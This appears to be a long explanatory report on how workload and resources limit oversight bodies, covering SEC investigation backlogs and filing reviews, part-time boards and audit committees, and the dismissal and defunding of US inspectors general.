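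The formula assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average, that each needs a random amount of work, and that a single team finishes one case before starting another. It gives a long-run average, which an office near full load may take years to reach. Real regulators have many people working on many cases at once, and their investigations can last for years. With many people working at once, delay stays low until the office is closer to full load, then rises steeply. The model is more useful for showing how delay grows with load than for predicting the delay at a particular agency.

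The formula also assumes that the office accepts every case. Real offices practise triage, sorting cases by importance and postponing or dropping some. If the office with a capacity of 95 turned away 5 of its 90 cases, the average time would fall back to 37 days. Anyone who judged the office by its speed would see no effect from the staff cut, but the cut could still do harm, depending on which five cases the office dropped.

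### How backlog affected SEC investigations

The SEC keeps its investigations confidential, so for a long time outsiders could not see how busy its enforcement offices were. *Wearing out the Watchdog* (Bonsall, Holzman and Miller, 2024) uses a newer dataset that lists the companies under formal investigation and when each case opened and closed. It measures an office's backlog as the number of investigations open at a given time. The data run from 2000 to mid-2017, according to *The Importance of Private Securities Litigation* (Foglietta and Balser, 2021).

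The researchers then looked at companies that had restated their accounts, that is, corrected figures they had already published. A restatement is likely to attract the SEC's attention whether or not an office is busy. In *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations*, a summary of their work on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report that a rise of one standard deviation in backlog lowered the chance of an investigation by 10.4 percent in relative terms. An office that normally investigated 20 of every 100 restating companies would then investigate about 18.

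Backlog made no detectable difference to whether the SEC investigated a restatement that involved revenue, or one where executives had sold a lot of their own shares while the accounts were wrong. The SEC had publicly named both as priorities. It had also named large losses to shareholders, but busy offices were less likely to investigate the restatements with the largest losses. These investigations take longer, which is especially hard on a busy office. An earlier version of the study, by Bonsall, Holzman and Miller (2019), found that busy offices also avoided complex restatements, larger companies and companies they knew less well. An overloaded office therefore seems to drop cases partly because they take a lot of work, and those cases can be the most harmful ones.

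Busy offices were also less likely to investigate companies that had recently lobbied the government. The researchers suggest that lobbying may work better when an agency is short of time.

For each standard deviation increase in backlog, the investigations an office opened took longer and were 19.4 percent less likely to end in an enforcement action. If both percentages are relative declines, a restating company's overall chance of facing an enforcement action fell by about 28 percent. Companies that faced one paid smaller penalties and had to make fewer changes to their governance. Backlog therefore weakened deterrence by reducing both the chance of being caught and the penalty.

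Foglietta and Balser, lawyers who represent investors in shareholder suits, argue that private litigation can take up cases the SEC neglects. But the study they rely on found that backlog indirectly made class-action suits less likely, because SEC enforcement actions tend to prompt such suits.

### Whether the dropped cases were weak

A badly run office might build up a large backlog and also open few new cases, without one causing the other. The mixed results for different kinds of case are some evidence against this explanation, since poor management would probably have hurt revenue cases too.

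The backlog is also an imprecise measure of workload, because some open cases may be dormant and take up little time. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the SEC consider procedures for closing inactive cases. Measurement error of this kind usually makes an effect look smaller than it is.

A busy office may be right to drop weak cases, but some evidence suggests that the SEC also drops stronger ones. Bonsall and colleagues compared companies that the SEC did not investigate in busy periods with companies that it did investigate in quiet ones. The uninvestigated companies later had poorer accounts and lower share returns, and investors relied less on their earnings announcements. If the SEC had dropped only trivial cases, these companies should have done at least as well as the others. The researchers call the evidence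 on accounts and returns modest. Busy periods for the SEC may also be bad periods for business, which would lower returns anyway.

Another study suggests that triage is partly sensible and partly defensive. Nathan Marshall, who conducted it with Eric Holzman and Brent Schmidt, describes it in Leeds School of Business' *Who Gets Investigated?* (2026). They used records of formal investigations, including cases closed without charges. Busy offices opened fewer investigations and gave more weight to two kinds of signal when choosing among companies. One was evidence of possible rule-breaking, such as complex activities or pressure to beat earnings forecasts, and investigations that began this way were far more likely to lead to enforcement. The other was criticism from analysts, journalists or litigants, and investigations it prompted were less likely to lead to charges.

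Marshall argues that the SEC opens some cases to avoid looking negligent. Its lawyers also have an incentive to open cases, since higher investigation rates were associated with more promotions and lower turnover, while case outcomes had little effect. A busy office may therefore keep a weak case that journalists are following and drop a stronger one that nobody has noticed.

### Reviews of company filings under pressure

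The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance reads companies' annual reports and sends a comment letter when it finds a possible breach of accounting rules or a gap in disclosure. US law requires it to review each company at least once every three years. Its workload changes for reasons that have little to do with how well it is run, so the effects of overload are easier to isolate there than in the enforcement offices.

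*How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2019) uses the timing of annual reports to study how workload affects SEC reviews. About 71 percent of the companies in the sample ended their financial year in December, so their reports reached reviewers at about the same time. June, the next most common month, accounted for 6 percent. The sample had 26,620 annual reports for 2005 to 2013, of which 7,386 received comment letters.

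After adjusting for size, debt, industry and other traits, the study found that a letter was about 1.6 percentage points less likely in the busy season. An unadjusted comparison gives the wrong answer because December companies tend to be larger and the SEC reviews large companies more often, so they received more letters than others. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company without a letter had a clean review or no review, so the study estimated the chance of a review and the chance of a letter after a review separately.

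The letters that reviewers did send in the busy season were more often about serious problems. Based on the study's coefficients, the odds that a letter led to a restatement were about 26 percent higher, and the odds that it raised a question about revenue were about 12 percent higher. Only 303 of the 7,386 letters led to a restatement, so a 26 percent increase in the odds means a rise from roughly 4 percent of letters to 5 percent.

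Letters also took longer. The gap between a company's report and the first letter averaged 152 days. The study's coefficient for the busy season is 46.9 days, but this is not the average delay because the model lets the delay vary with a company's traits. Adjusting for size alone reduces the figure to about 17 days for a company of average size. Larger companies waited less, which suggests that reviewers moved them up the queue.

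Gunny and Hermis tested whether reviewers missed serious problems by taking 16,249 reports that the SEC had very probably reviewed and looking for restatements that no comment letter had prompted. These were no more common among companies whose fiscal years end in December than among others. This is reassuring, although the data would not include problems that nobody ever found. The busy season is also predictable, and a former SEC employee told the researchers that the review offices hired temporary staff for it.

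Unexpected work seems to do more damage. The same reviewers check filings for share offerings and acquisitions, which come in unpredictable waves. Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, compared letters about regular reports written during abnormally large waves with those written at other times. Letters written during the waves were worse on all three measures of quality, which covered the inputs to the letters, the outputs and the companies' responses. In the quarter after the SEC resolved the issues in those letters, the companies' share prices also responded less to earnings news, and the gap between what insiders and investors knew was wider.

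The two studies also measured different outcomes. Gunny and Hermis looked for serious errors that reviewers had missed, while Ege and colleagues measured the quality of the letters and how investors behaved afterwards. Reviewers could write worse letters and still catch the most serious errors. Share offerings also tend to surge in booms, when companies' reports may differ in ways that are hard to adjust for.

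When the SEC made some companies file reports in a more machine-readable format, it became more likely to send them comment letters. Xu (2024), in *Do Machine-Readable Disclosures Facilitate Regulatory Scrutiny?*, found that the increase was greater in the busy season and when reviewers were under heavy pressure. This is further evidence that workload was the constraint, because easier reading should have made less difference at those times if reviewers had already been reading everything they wanted to.

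### Reading a falling number of actions

The SEC's enforcement actions fell 40 percent in two years, from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The decline could mean that companies broke fewer rules, that fewer people were looking for violations, or that the SEC chose different cases.

The SEC's enforcement division lost 18 percent of its 1,305 employees in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026). But the agency's leaders also changed its priorities. In April the SEC (2026) said that the previous leadership had pursued large numbers of cases without direct harm to investors and had rushed to bring many of them before the presidential inauguration. It said it now concentrates on fraud, where a case can take two years or more to produce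 results. Money returned to harmed investors rose from $262 million in 2025 to $731 million in 2026, although much of that may come from older cases.

A change in the law could also have reduced the number of actions, even with the same staff and the same amount of fraud. McCombs School of Business' *Securities Watchdogs Bark More, Bite Less* reports that the SEC used to file many quick cases before its own administrative judges each September, just before its annual count closed. The Supreme Court has since ruled that defendants may have a jury trial, which pushes the agency towards slower civil suits.

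Figures on earlier stages of the work would help to separate these explanations:

| Reason for fewer actions | Restatements and other warning signs | Share that the SEC investigates | Length of investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less misconduct | Fall | Steady | Steady or shorter |
| Fewer staff | Steady | Falls, even for some of the most harmful cases | Longer |
| Shift towards fraud | Steady | Falls for minor breaches only | Longer |

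The most useful column is the share investigated, which the SEC does not publish. It reported that it investigated and closed 1,095 matters in fiscal 2025 without bringing a case, but that figure does not show how many were weak and how many were strong cases that staff had no time to finish.

The number of comment letters the SEC released fell sharply between January and August 2025, after the division that issues them had lost 27 of its 299 reviewers. Jenkins (2025), in *Shadow SEC Cites "Dramatic & Worrisome Decline" in Comment Letters*, reports that a group of law professors blamed the staff cuts. He also quotes an analyst who thought the cause was hard to establish, because outsiders can't see how many reviews take place or how reviewers judge what deserves a letter. The time the SEC took to publish letters after closing a review grew from 28 days in April to 100 in August. Staff working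 near capacity would produce this kind of delay, but so would a decision to give publication a lower priority.

Some effects of lost staff may take years to appear in any of these figures. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) reports that SEC officials told the inspector general they could still do their work after the departures, but that the effects of skills gaps might not be apparent at once. Responding with targets for the number of cases also carries a risk. According to the same statement, the inspector general reviewed how the SEC chose which broker-dealers to examine and found that planning had focused too much on numerical targets, which may have drawn examiners' attention away from risk.

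## Boards and audit committees: part-time overseers who rely on management

Outside directors spend a few weeks a year overseeing a company, while the SEC's lawyers and the Federal Reserve's examiners work full time. These directors are board members who have no job in the company's management, and they usually have a job elsewhere or seats on other boards. They make up most of the board at a typical listed US company and all of its audit committee.

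### How an outside director spends the year

The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart polled 751 US directors for its *Director Pulse Survey* (2024). Those at public companies reported an average of 242 hours of board work a year, about 30 eight-hour days, including preparation, travel and conversations with managers between meetings. Ten such directors together work about 2,400 hours a year, little more than one full-time employee. The average is uncertain, as the 2023 edition reported 321 hours, though that figure came from only 95 people, who described their most complex board.

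In the 2023 survey, 58 percent of public-company directors reported spending no more than six hours a month on audit committee work for their most demanding board, including meetings and reading. At six hours a month each, four members would spend a total of 288 hours a year, or about seven weeks of one person's full-time work. In Spencer Stuart's *Nominating/Governance Chair Survey 2025*, 69 percent of the chairs spent ten hours or less a year on planning for the chief executive's succession, although it ranked second on their agenda.

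European figures are similar. The ECB's *Report on declared time commitment of non-executive directors in the SSM* (2026) covers 4,200 appointments at banks the European Central Bank supervises. Ordinary outside directors declared an average of 28 days a year for the bank, ranging from 10 to 60, and held four directorships on average. Directors declared 52.7 days at banks with more than €100 billion in assets and 30.3 at banks with less than €2 billion. The larger banks were at least fifty times the size of the smaller ones, but their directors declared only 1.7 times as many days. By Eisenbach and colleagues' lowest estimate, supervisors would need more than seven times the hours at a bank fifty times larger to keep the risk of distress the same.

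The average time that bank directors declared to the ECB was 22.2 days in 2019, but their work may not have increased by as much as the figures suggest, because they declare these numbers when the ECB assesses whether they are fit for the job. In 2018 the ECB attached conditions, obligations or recommendations about time to roughly one in five of the directors it assessed, and in 2019 it published the averages, so banks know which answers look low. But in Korn Ferry's *2026 Non-Executive Director Pay Report* (2026), 80 percent of British and Irish directors also said the job had taken more time over the past five years. Few UK companies disclose how much time they expect, and the disclosed figures range from 14 to 30 days a year, according to Board Agenda's *UK non-executive directors' pay falls in real terms* (2025).

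Directors spend much of their board time on material from managers, who write most of the papers that directors read before meetings. Several directors in Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey complained that management presentations also take up large parts of the meetings. Some said the most important discussions took place in the sessions without managers, which got little time on the agenda. Three-quarters of respondents nevertheless thought they had enough meeting time to cover the relevant topics.

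*What do Boards Really Do?*, by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, analysed board minutes from eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. The boards were given only one option on 99 percent of the issues they discussed, and they disagreed with the chief executive about 3 percent of the time. They asked for more information on 8 percent of the issues and took some initiative on another 8 percent. They were not entirely passive, since in 63 percent of meetings they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive's position.

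### Formal and real authority

A board can have the legal right to reject any proposal and still approve nearly all of them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how a board that behaves sensibly can keep its formal authority, the right to decide, and still lose real authority to its managers. The paper models a superior and a subordinate, and its first example is a board of directors and its management.

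The two must choose a project from several that look alike at the start. Some of these would be so harmful that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Events then proceed in four steps:

1. The superior and the subordinate each decide how much effort to put into learning what the projects are worth. More effort gives a better chance of finding out.
2. The subordinate, if he has found out, proposes the project he likes best.
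3. The superior, if she has found out, picks the project that is best for her and overrules him where they differ.
4. If she has not found out, she approves his proposal. She knows that he chose it for his own benefit, but it is still better for her on average than nothing or a guess.

Ignoring the cost of her own effort, the superior's expected gain is

expected gain = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

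E is the chance that the superior learns the projects' values, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. B is the value to the superior of her favourite project. α is the fraction of B that she gets, on average, from the subordinate's favourite project, so it measures how well their interests agree.

A superior with too many matters to oversee finds each extra hour of study harder to spare, so she studies each proposal less. Aghion and Tirole conclude that she keeps her formal authority but loses real authority, and endorses many projects that are worse for her. Urgent decisions have the same effect because they leave her less time to investigate. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait until they receive the annual report usually have little choice but to approve it.

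The superior's lack of information also has a benefit, because a subordinate who expects her to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. To illustrate both effects with an invented example, suppose the subordinate's chance of finding out equals the chance that the superior does not, and the superior's favourite project is worth 100.

| | Superior learns the values half the time | Superior learns the values a tenth of the time |
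|---|---|---|
| She chooses the project herself | 50% | 10% |
| She approves his proposal | 25% | 81% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 25% | 9% |
| Her expected gain if α is 0.6 | 65 | 59 |
| Her expected gain if α is 0.8 | 70 | 75 |

A less attentive superior approves the subordinate's proposals far more often. This leaves her worse off when their interests differ a lot (α = 0.6) but better off when they mostly agree (α = 0.8).

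This benefit depends on the kind of decision. Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from cases where everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or tax evasion, and closer checking makes the subordinate behave better. Most of an audit committee's work is of this kind, since everybody knows that false accounts are wrong. A board that reviews a new factory or an acquisition is closer to the model, and too much checking there could discourage good ideas.

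The model implies that a committee without its own staff will approve what managers propose, however strong its legal powers, if its members learn only what managers tell them. Dividing the work among more directors may not help, because each gets only a share of the benefit of reading the papers and can hope that a colleague has read them. Managers also have a reason to withhold information when their interests differ from the board's, because a better-informed board would overrule them more often. Safety committees at AI companies face the same problem if the people who want to release a model also write the summary of its tests.

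A low rate of disagreement is weak evidence that a board has lost real authority, because managers who know what a board will reject may never propose it. Aghion and Tirole warn that a count of overruled proposals must allow for this self-censorship. The 3 percent in the Israeli minutes could therefore come from well-informed boards that managers were careful not to provoke, or from boards that knew too little to object. The second explanation fits better with the fact that boards saw only one option in almost every case, since a board has trouble judging a proposal without alternatives.

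### Evidence on directors' time

If time matters, boards whose members hold many other seats should oversee less well. This is hard to test because companies compete for able directors, so the busiest directors may also be the most able, which could hide any effect of having less time.

Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, studied 508 large US industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They called a board busy if at least half of its outside directors held three or more directorships, as was true of 21 percent of the boards. Comparing each company with itself over time, they found slightly worse results when its board was busy. Return on assets was 0.24 percentage points lower, and the market-to-book ratio, which compares a company's market value with the value in its accounts, was 0.04 lower. The drop in market-to-book is about as large as earlier research found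 when a board grows from eight members to nine.

Whether a board counts as busy depends on the measure. In 1993, outside directors at MGM Grand held an average of 3.7 seats and those at Clorox 2.7, but only Clorox's board was busy under Fich and Shivdasani's definition, because one MGM Grand director held 8 of the group's 11 seats. When Fich and Shivdasani used the average instead, the link with market-to-book ratios disappeared. They argue that a few people with many seats distort the average, but a result that depends this much on the definition deserves some caution.

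Their evidence on chief executives bears more directly on oversight. The boards in the sample forced out a chief executive in about 2 percent of years. A 50 percent fall in return on assets relative to the industry raised that chance by 3.5 percentage points if the outside directors were not busy, and by 0.6 points if they were. Boards with a majority of busy outside directors were about as slow to react as insider-dominated boards. This suggests that a company gains little from independent directors who lack time, although the result rests on only 58 forced departures.

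Share prices showed a similar pattern. When a busy director's departure meant the board was no longer busy, the company's shares rose 2.2 percent more than the market's movement would predict, compared with 0.7 percent when the board remained busy. However, directors choose when to leave, and busy ones are more likely to leave a company that is doing badly.

Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014), in *Distracted Directors*, avoided this problem by using the deaths of fellow directors. Suppose a director sits on the boards of companies A and B, and a fellow director at A dies. If the two served on the same committee, the survivor must take over some of the work there and has less time for B. If they served on different committees, the survivor's workload changes little. Nothing has happened at B in either case, so the difference between the two groups should reflect the lost time.

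The researchers found 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007, which affected 2,551 companies in B's position. After sudden deaths, companies whose director had served on the same committee as the deceased lost 1.55 percent of their market value, while the comparison group showed no significant change, a difference of 1.74 percentage points. The losses were larger when the surviving director was already busy or served on the audit committee. The affected companies' reported earnings later became less reliable, and their chief executives extracted more pay. These later effects matter because share prices reflect only what investors expect.

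Hauser (2018), in *Busy Directors and Firm Performance*, studied what happens when directors gain time. When one company buys another, most of the acquired company's directors lose their seats, which leaves them more time for any other boards they serve on. Each lost seat was associated with a temporary rise in return on assets of about 0.3 percentage points at the directors' other companies, or nearly $6 million of operating income for the median company in the sample. Directors were also about 4 percent more likely to join a committee on each board where they remained.

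Hauser tested whether the merger itself, rather than the extra time, had improved these directors. The gains were especially large when the lost seat was far away, which fits a saving in travel, and bids that collapsed before completion had no such effect. Daniliuc, Li and Wee (2021), in *Busy directors and firm performance*, repeated the analysis on a longer sample and confirmed the gains. The effect of time is more credible than either the deaths or the mergers would make it alone, because it appears both when directors' work increased and when it decreased.

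Other researchers have studied temporary distractions. Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable Are Independent Directors?*, estimate that about 20 percent of independent directors are seriously distracted in a typical year. Companies with more distracted directors had lower value and poorer accounting, particularly when those directors held key monitoring roles. Renjie and Verwijmeren, in *Director Attention and Firm Value*, looked at directors who also held a board seat in an unrelated industry that experienced a shock. These directors attended significantly fewer meetings, and the managers they oversaw became less active. Lax oversight may therefore lead to idle managers as well as the reckless growth that Kandrac and Schlusche found at Dallas thrifts.

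### When busy directors are worth having

Seats on other boards also bring experience and contacts. *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan, 2011) examined venture-backed companies that had recently gone public. About half had busy boards. The busy directors were more experienced and better connected, and the study found no evidence that they harmed the companies. One executive, whose mentor sat on 19 other boards, said 20 minutes with the mentor was worth hours with someone less experienced.

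In the published version of the study, Field and colleagues extended the comparison to older companies and found that busy boards added value at all but the most established firms. The benefit was lowest among the Forbes 500, which probably need monitoring more than advice, while young companies mostly need advice. Fich and Shivdasani drew their companies from the Forbes 500, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

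A director who loses a board seat may also lose access to information. Brown, Dai and Zur (2018), in *Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?*, found that gains from a lighter workload vanished or became losses when the lost seat was on a very well-connected board.

Researchers therefore disagree about legal limits on the number of seats. European law limits directors of significant banks to four outside directorships, or to two if they also hold an executive one, but several seats in the same group can count as one. Falato and colleagues think limits may protect shareholders against sudden extra work, while Field and colleagues oppose general limits. Fich and Shivdasani decline to endorse limits, as does Hauser, partly because their studies measured the costs of extra seats but not the benefits. The evidence best supports limiting other commitments only for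 people who do demanding monitoring work, such as audit committee members at large companies.

### What an audit committee needs

Audit committees can lack other things besides time. DeZoort, Hermanson and colleagues (2002), in *Audit Committee Effectiveness*, reviewed the research and grouped the requirements under four headings. Composition covers members' independence and expertise. Authority covers their formal responsibilities and their influence. Resources include enough members and access to managers and to internal and outside auditors. Diligence is the effort members put in, which turns the other three into oversight. Researchers often measure diligence by counting meetings, because public documents contain little evidence of members' attention and persistence.

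Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires US public companies to disclose whether their audit committee has a financial expert and, if not, to explain why. The SEC first proposed a narrow definition of a financial expert that required accounting experience. After companies objected, it adopted a broader one that includes, for example, people who have supervised those who prepare accounts.

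DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, compared the two definitions by studying share prices when 702 new outside directors joined audit committees in the years before the Act. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert but did not react to other financial experts. The SEC's broad definition therefore includes people whose appointment investors did not value. The result also suggests that general experience in a field is a poor substitute for the specific skill a committee needs.

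The gains were concentrated in companies that already had strong governance. An accounting expert may find an error, but a weak committee may be unable to make managers correct it. This fits Aghion and Tirole's account, in which expertise makes learning easier but helps only a superior who can use what she learns. The evidence is about investors' expectations, though, and they may have been wrong about how much the experts would achieve.

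Directors also rate their board's expertise more highly than chief executives do. In Spencer Stuart's *2025 U.S. Board Index*, 63 percent of directors but only 43 percent of chief executives said the board had specific expertise in the company's most pressing issues. Both groups have an interest in the answer, since directors are judging themselves and chief executives are judging the people who can fire them.

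### Hired advisers and internal auditors

An audit committee that lacks expertise can hire outside advisers. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers often had the main say in choosing the outside auditor, whose job was to check their accounts. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting than for the audit. Section 301 of the Act led to the listing rule that puts the audit committee in charge of the auditor and requires the company to pay for the committee's advisers and ordinary administrative expenses. Managers therefore cannot legally veto an adviser by refusing to pay.

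This removes the budget as an obstacle, but the committee still has to know when it needs help. A committee that has heard nothing worrying has no reason to hire a forensic accountant, and the people best placed to alert it are often the managers whose work the accountant would examine. Advisers also depend on the company's records and staff for their facts. They work best when the committee already has a specific question, such as whether an employee's complaint about the accounts is true, because ongoing scrutiny needs someone who is there all year.

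Internal auditors are employees who check a company's operations and controls and report to the board as well as to management. They have far more time than the audit committee and know the company well. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, which an outside firm may provide, and requires the audit committee to meet the internal auditors separately from management. Nasdaq, the other main US exchange, proposed a similar requirement in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected to the cost.

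Managers often control internal auditors' pay, budgets and careers. At many companies, the job is also a training post for future managers, so an auditor may have to criticize a department she hopes to join. The audit committee can reduce this pressure if it approves the audit plan and budget and chooses the head of internal audit.

For *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) surveyed the heads of internal audit at large US companies about their departments' competence and independence. Independence depended on how much of a department's oversight came from the audit committee rather than management. They compared the answers with the quality of the companies' financial reports and found that internal audit improved the reports only when it was both competent and independent.

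Internal auditors need both competence and independence to keep an audit committee informed. Suppose they find 80 percent of the serious problems but feel free to report only a quarter of those. The committee then hears about 20 percent. Training them to find every problem would raise that to 25 percent, but it would rise to 40 percent if they instead felt free to report half of what they found. Extra staff or training would therefore do the most good at companies whose auditors are already independent.

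The survey relied on heads of internal audit to describe their own departments, but self-praise would not easily explain the main result, since neither competence nor independence made a difference on its own. However, companies that take their accounts seriously may both give their auditors more independence and report more honestly.

### Proposals for boards with staff

Some scholars think part-time boards need more than advisers and internal auditors. Gilson and Gordon (2019) argue in *Board 3.0* that today's outside directors know too little, have too few resources and have too little at stake to judge the strategy of a complex company. They would add a few directors with the time, information and motivation to do so. These directors would sit on a strategy review committee, supported by an office of analysts, and would be paid mostly in shares that they hold for years. Ordinary directors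 would still handle compliance and the accounts.

Gilson and Gordon model their design on private equity, in which a fund buys a whole company and puts its own people on the board. The fund's analysts study the company closely, so the directors don't have to rely on managers to understand it. In Aghion and Tirole's framework, the analysts make it easier for directors to learn about the company, and the fund's large stake gives them more to gain from doing so. Gilson and Gordon present the design as an option for companies whose business is hard to understand from outside, not for every board.

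Part of private equity's success may not carry over to public companies. A fund owns most or all of its company, so its directors keep much of the gain from good oversight, while a public company has thousands of shareholders with different interests. Some of the new directors might come from investment funds with a large stake, and they might favour plans that suit their own fund. Having two kinds of directors also creates an information gap inside the board, and ordinary directors might start approving what the strategy committee recommends, as they used to approve what managers recommended.

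In *Boards-R-Us* (2014), Bainbridge and Henderson propose that companies hire a firm to act as the board, as they hire an audit firm. A firm with many clients could employ full-time specialists, compare companies and spread the cost of research. It would also have a reputation to protect across all its clients, whereas investors can see almost nothing of what a single director contributes. The main legal obstacle is that Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person.

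The audit industry is a discouraging precedent for board firms. Four firms audit nearly all the largest US companies, which leaves a dissatisfied client few alternatives. A board firm could also face Andersen's conflict of interest if it sold other services to its clients or depended on managers' goodwill to keep a contract. Bainbridge and Henderson's proposal would increase the time and expertise available to a board, but shareholders would need a way to judge and replace the firm without relying on managers' advice.

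Better oversight can also have drawbacks. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011), in *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring*, studied companies where most independent directors served on at least two of the three main monitoring committees (audit, compensation and nominating). These boards monitored better. They were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results, gave executives less excess pay, and oversaw companies that manipulated earnings less. But their companies made worse acquisitions and innovated less. Overall, the companies were worth less, especially if they were complex or depended on acquisitions or innovation.

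The pattern fits Aghion and Tirole's distinction between two kinds of decision. Closer checking improved behaviour where everyone knew what counted as wrong, but did harm where the company needed managers to come up with new ideas. Companies choose their own committee structures, so some of the difference may come from the kind of company that asks its directors to monitor so much.

Faleye and colleagues also measured monitoring that increases when the same few directors take on extra committee work. The lost advice may come from overloading those directors, in which case a committee could avoid some of the loss by having staff do the checking. Staff would not prevent the rest of the loss if managers become cautious whenever anyone checks them.

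## Inspectors general: when the overseen side controls the budget

The offices of US inspectors general employ about 13,800 people who oversee federal agencies all year, but the president and the agency heads help decide the offices' budgets, staffing and leadership. Audit committees, by contrast, can make their companies pay for advisers but have little time to use them.

### Appointment, dismissal and money

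The president appoints 35 of the 70 statutory inspectors general with the Senate's consent, including those at the Cabinet departments, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agency heads appoint the other 35, mostly at smaller bodies. The law requires the president and agency heads to ignore political affiliation and choose people with proven ability in fields such as auditing, law or investigations. An agency head cannot block an inspector general's audit except, in some cases, on national security grounds.

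Only two inspectors general serve fixed terms. The president can dismiss the ones he appoints without Congress's agreement, but in most cases he must first give both houses 30 days' notice and a substantive reason. The Postal Service's inspector general has much stronger protection and can be removed only for a cause such as neglect of duty, and only if at least seven of the nine postal governors and three members of a separate commission agree. When a post that the president fills falls vacant, a deputy normally takes over, but the president can instead pick someone else who has recently worked in an inspector general's office.

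An inspector general's budget passes through the executive branch before it reaches Congress. Each year the inspector general sends an estimate to the agency head, who sends a request to the president. The president's budget must include both the inspector general's original estimate and the president's own figure, along with any comment from the inspector general that the president's figure would "substantially inhibit" the office's work. Congress then sets the amount. It gives presidentially appointed inspectors general a separate account, which makes it hard for the agency to spend the money on something else. Most other inspectors general share their agency's account. CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* (2026), from the council that coordinates inspectors general, counts 22 offices without dedicated funding.

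### Large differences between departments

The offices together cost $3.9 billion a year, or 0.06 percent of federal spending, according to the Cato Institute's *Trump Cuts Inspectors General*. Rough figures for 2024 show how far individual offices are from that average:

| Overseen organization | Inspector general's budget as a share of spending | Inspector general's staff per 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
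| Department of Education | 0.03% | 50 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 0.09% | 2 to 3 |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | 1% | 8 |

The Education Department's inspector general had about twenty times as many staff per department employee as the Veterans Affairs inspector general, but only a third as much funding per dollar of department spending. Education distributed its grants and loans through about 4,000 employees, while Veterans Affairs ran a hospital system with more than 450,000. The IRS's inspector general looks well funded relative to its agency's spending because the IRS spends little, but the inspector general's budget was about 0.003 percent of the roughly $5 trillion in taxes the IRS collects each year.

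### The dismissals and the loss of staff

In January 2025, days into his second term, President Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general without the 30 days' notice the law requires. Democrats on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee counted 18 in the first week and one more later. The Cato Institute's count, which includes people the administration forced out, had reached at least 21 by April 2026. Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 a federal judge held that the president had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because he could dismiss them again after giving 30 days' notice.

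By spring 2026, more than 70 percent of the inspector general posts that need Senate confirmation were vacant, up from 32 percent when Trump took office (Piper, *Weakening the watchdogs*). The Senate had confirmed eight of his nominees, most of whom had worked in one of his administrations, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump's FY27 budget*. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) reports that one of them, Cheryl Mason, had been a senior adviser to the secretary of Veterans Affairs before she became that department's inspector general. In March, her fellow inspectors general elected her to chair their council.

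Administration officials have defended the changes by accusing inspectors general of corruption and partisanship. Some people inside the system are also optimistic, including an acting inspector general who welcomed the government's new focus on fraud (Newhouse, 2026, *Despite firings, acting IG says it's "the best time…"*).

The inspector general for tax administration, who oversees the IRS, had 800 employees in October 2024 and about 680 by July 2025. *IRS Watchdog Office Loses 15% of Workers Amid Wider Job Cuts* (Reynolds, 2025) attributes the loss to ordinary departures and two rounds of an offer that paid federal employees to resign. At the average Cabinet department, the inspector general's staff was 19 percent smaller in May 2026 than in December 2024.

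Congress did not cause these losses. On average, it has not cut funding for the Cabinet inspectors general since fiscal 2024, although the administration repeatedly asked it to. But the executive can reduce staff without Congress by paying people to leave or leaving vacancies open. According to Treasury Department budget papers, the regular budget of the department's inspector general was $47.9 million in 2024, and the request for 2026 was $47.2 million, or 1.5 percent less. But the number of staff paid from that budget was due to fall from 232 to 183, or 21 percent.

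For fiscal 2027 the president asked Congress to give the Cabinet inspectors general an average of 12 percent less than in 2024. Piper reports that the proposed cuts were 28 percent at Interior and Justice and 21 percent at Commerce, but only 6 percent at Defense and 2 percent at Health and Human Services. Trump had appointed the inspectors general at the last two departments, and the Senate had recently confirmed them. The five offices with the deepest combined cuts to staff and budget had no permanent leader and no nominee.

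### Fewer reports

The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that has criticized the administration's treatment of federal employees, counted the reports that Cabinet inspectors general issued from October 2025 to March 2026. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) compares them with the average for 2020 to 2024:

| | Audit reports | Investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
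| Departments with fewer reports | 11 of 13 | 8 of 11 |
| Departments with at least 30% fewer | 5 | 5 |
| Average change | −15% | −25% |
| Largest drop | Education, −66% | Housing and Urban Development, −59% |

Two departments issued more audit reports than before. The averages seem to give each department equal weight, regardless of the size of its office. The Partnership also counted every report equally, whether it covered a single clinic or a national program. It did not measure the reports' scope, but it saw little reason to think that the offices had switched to fewer, more ambitious ones.

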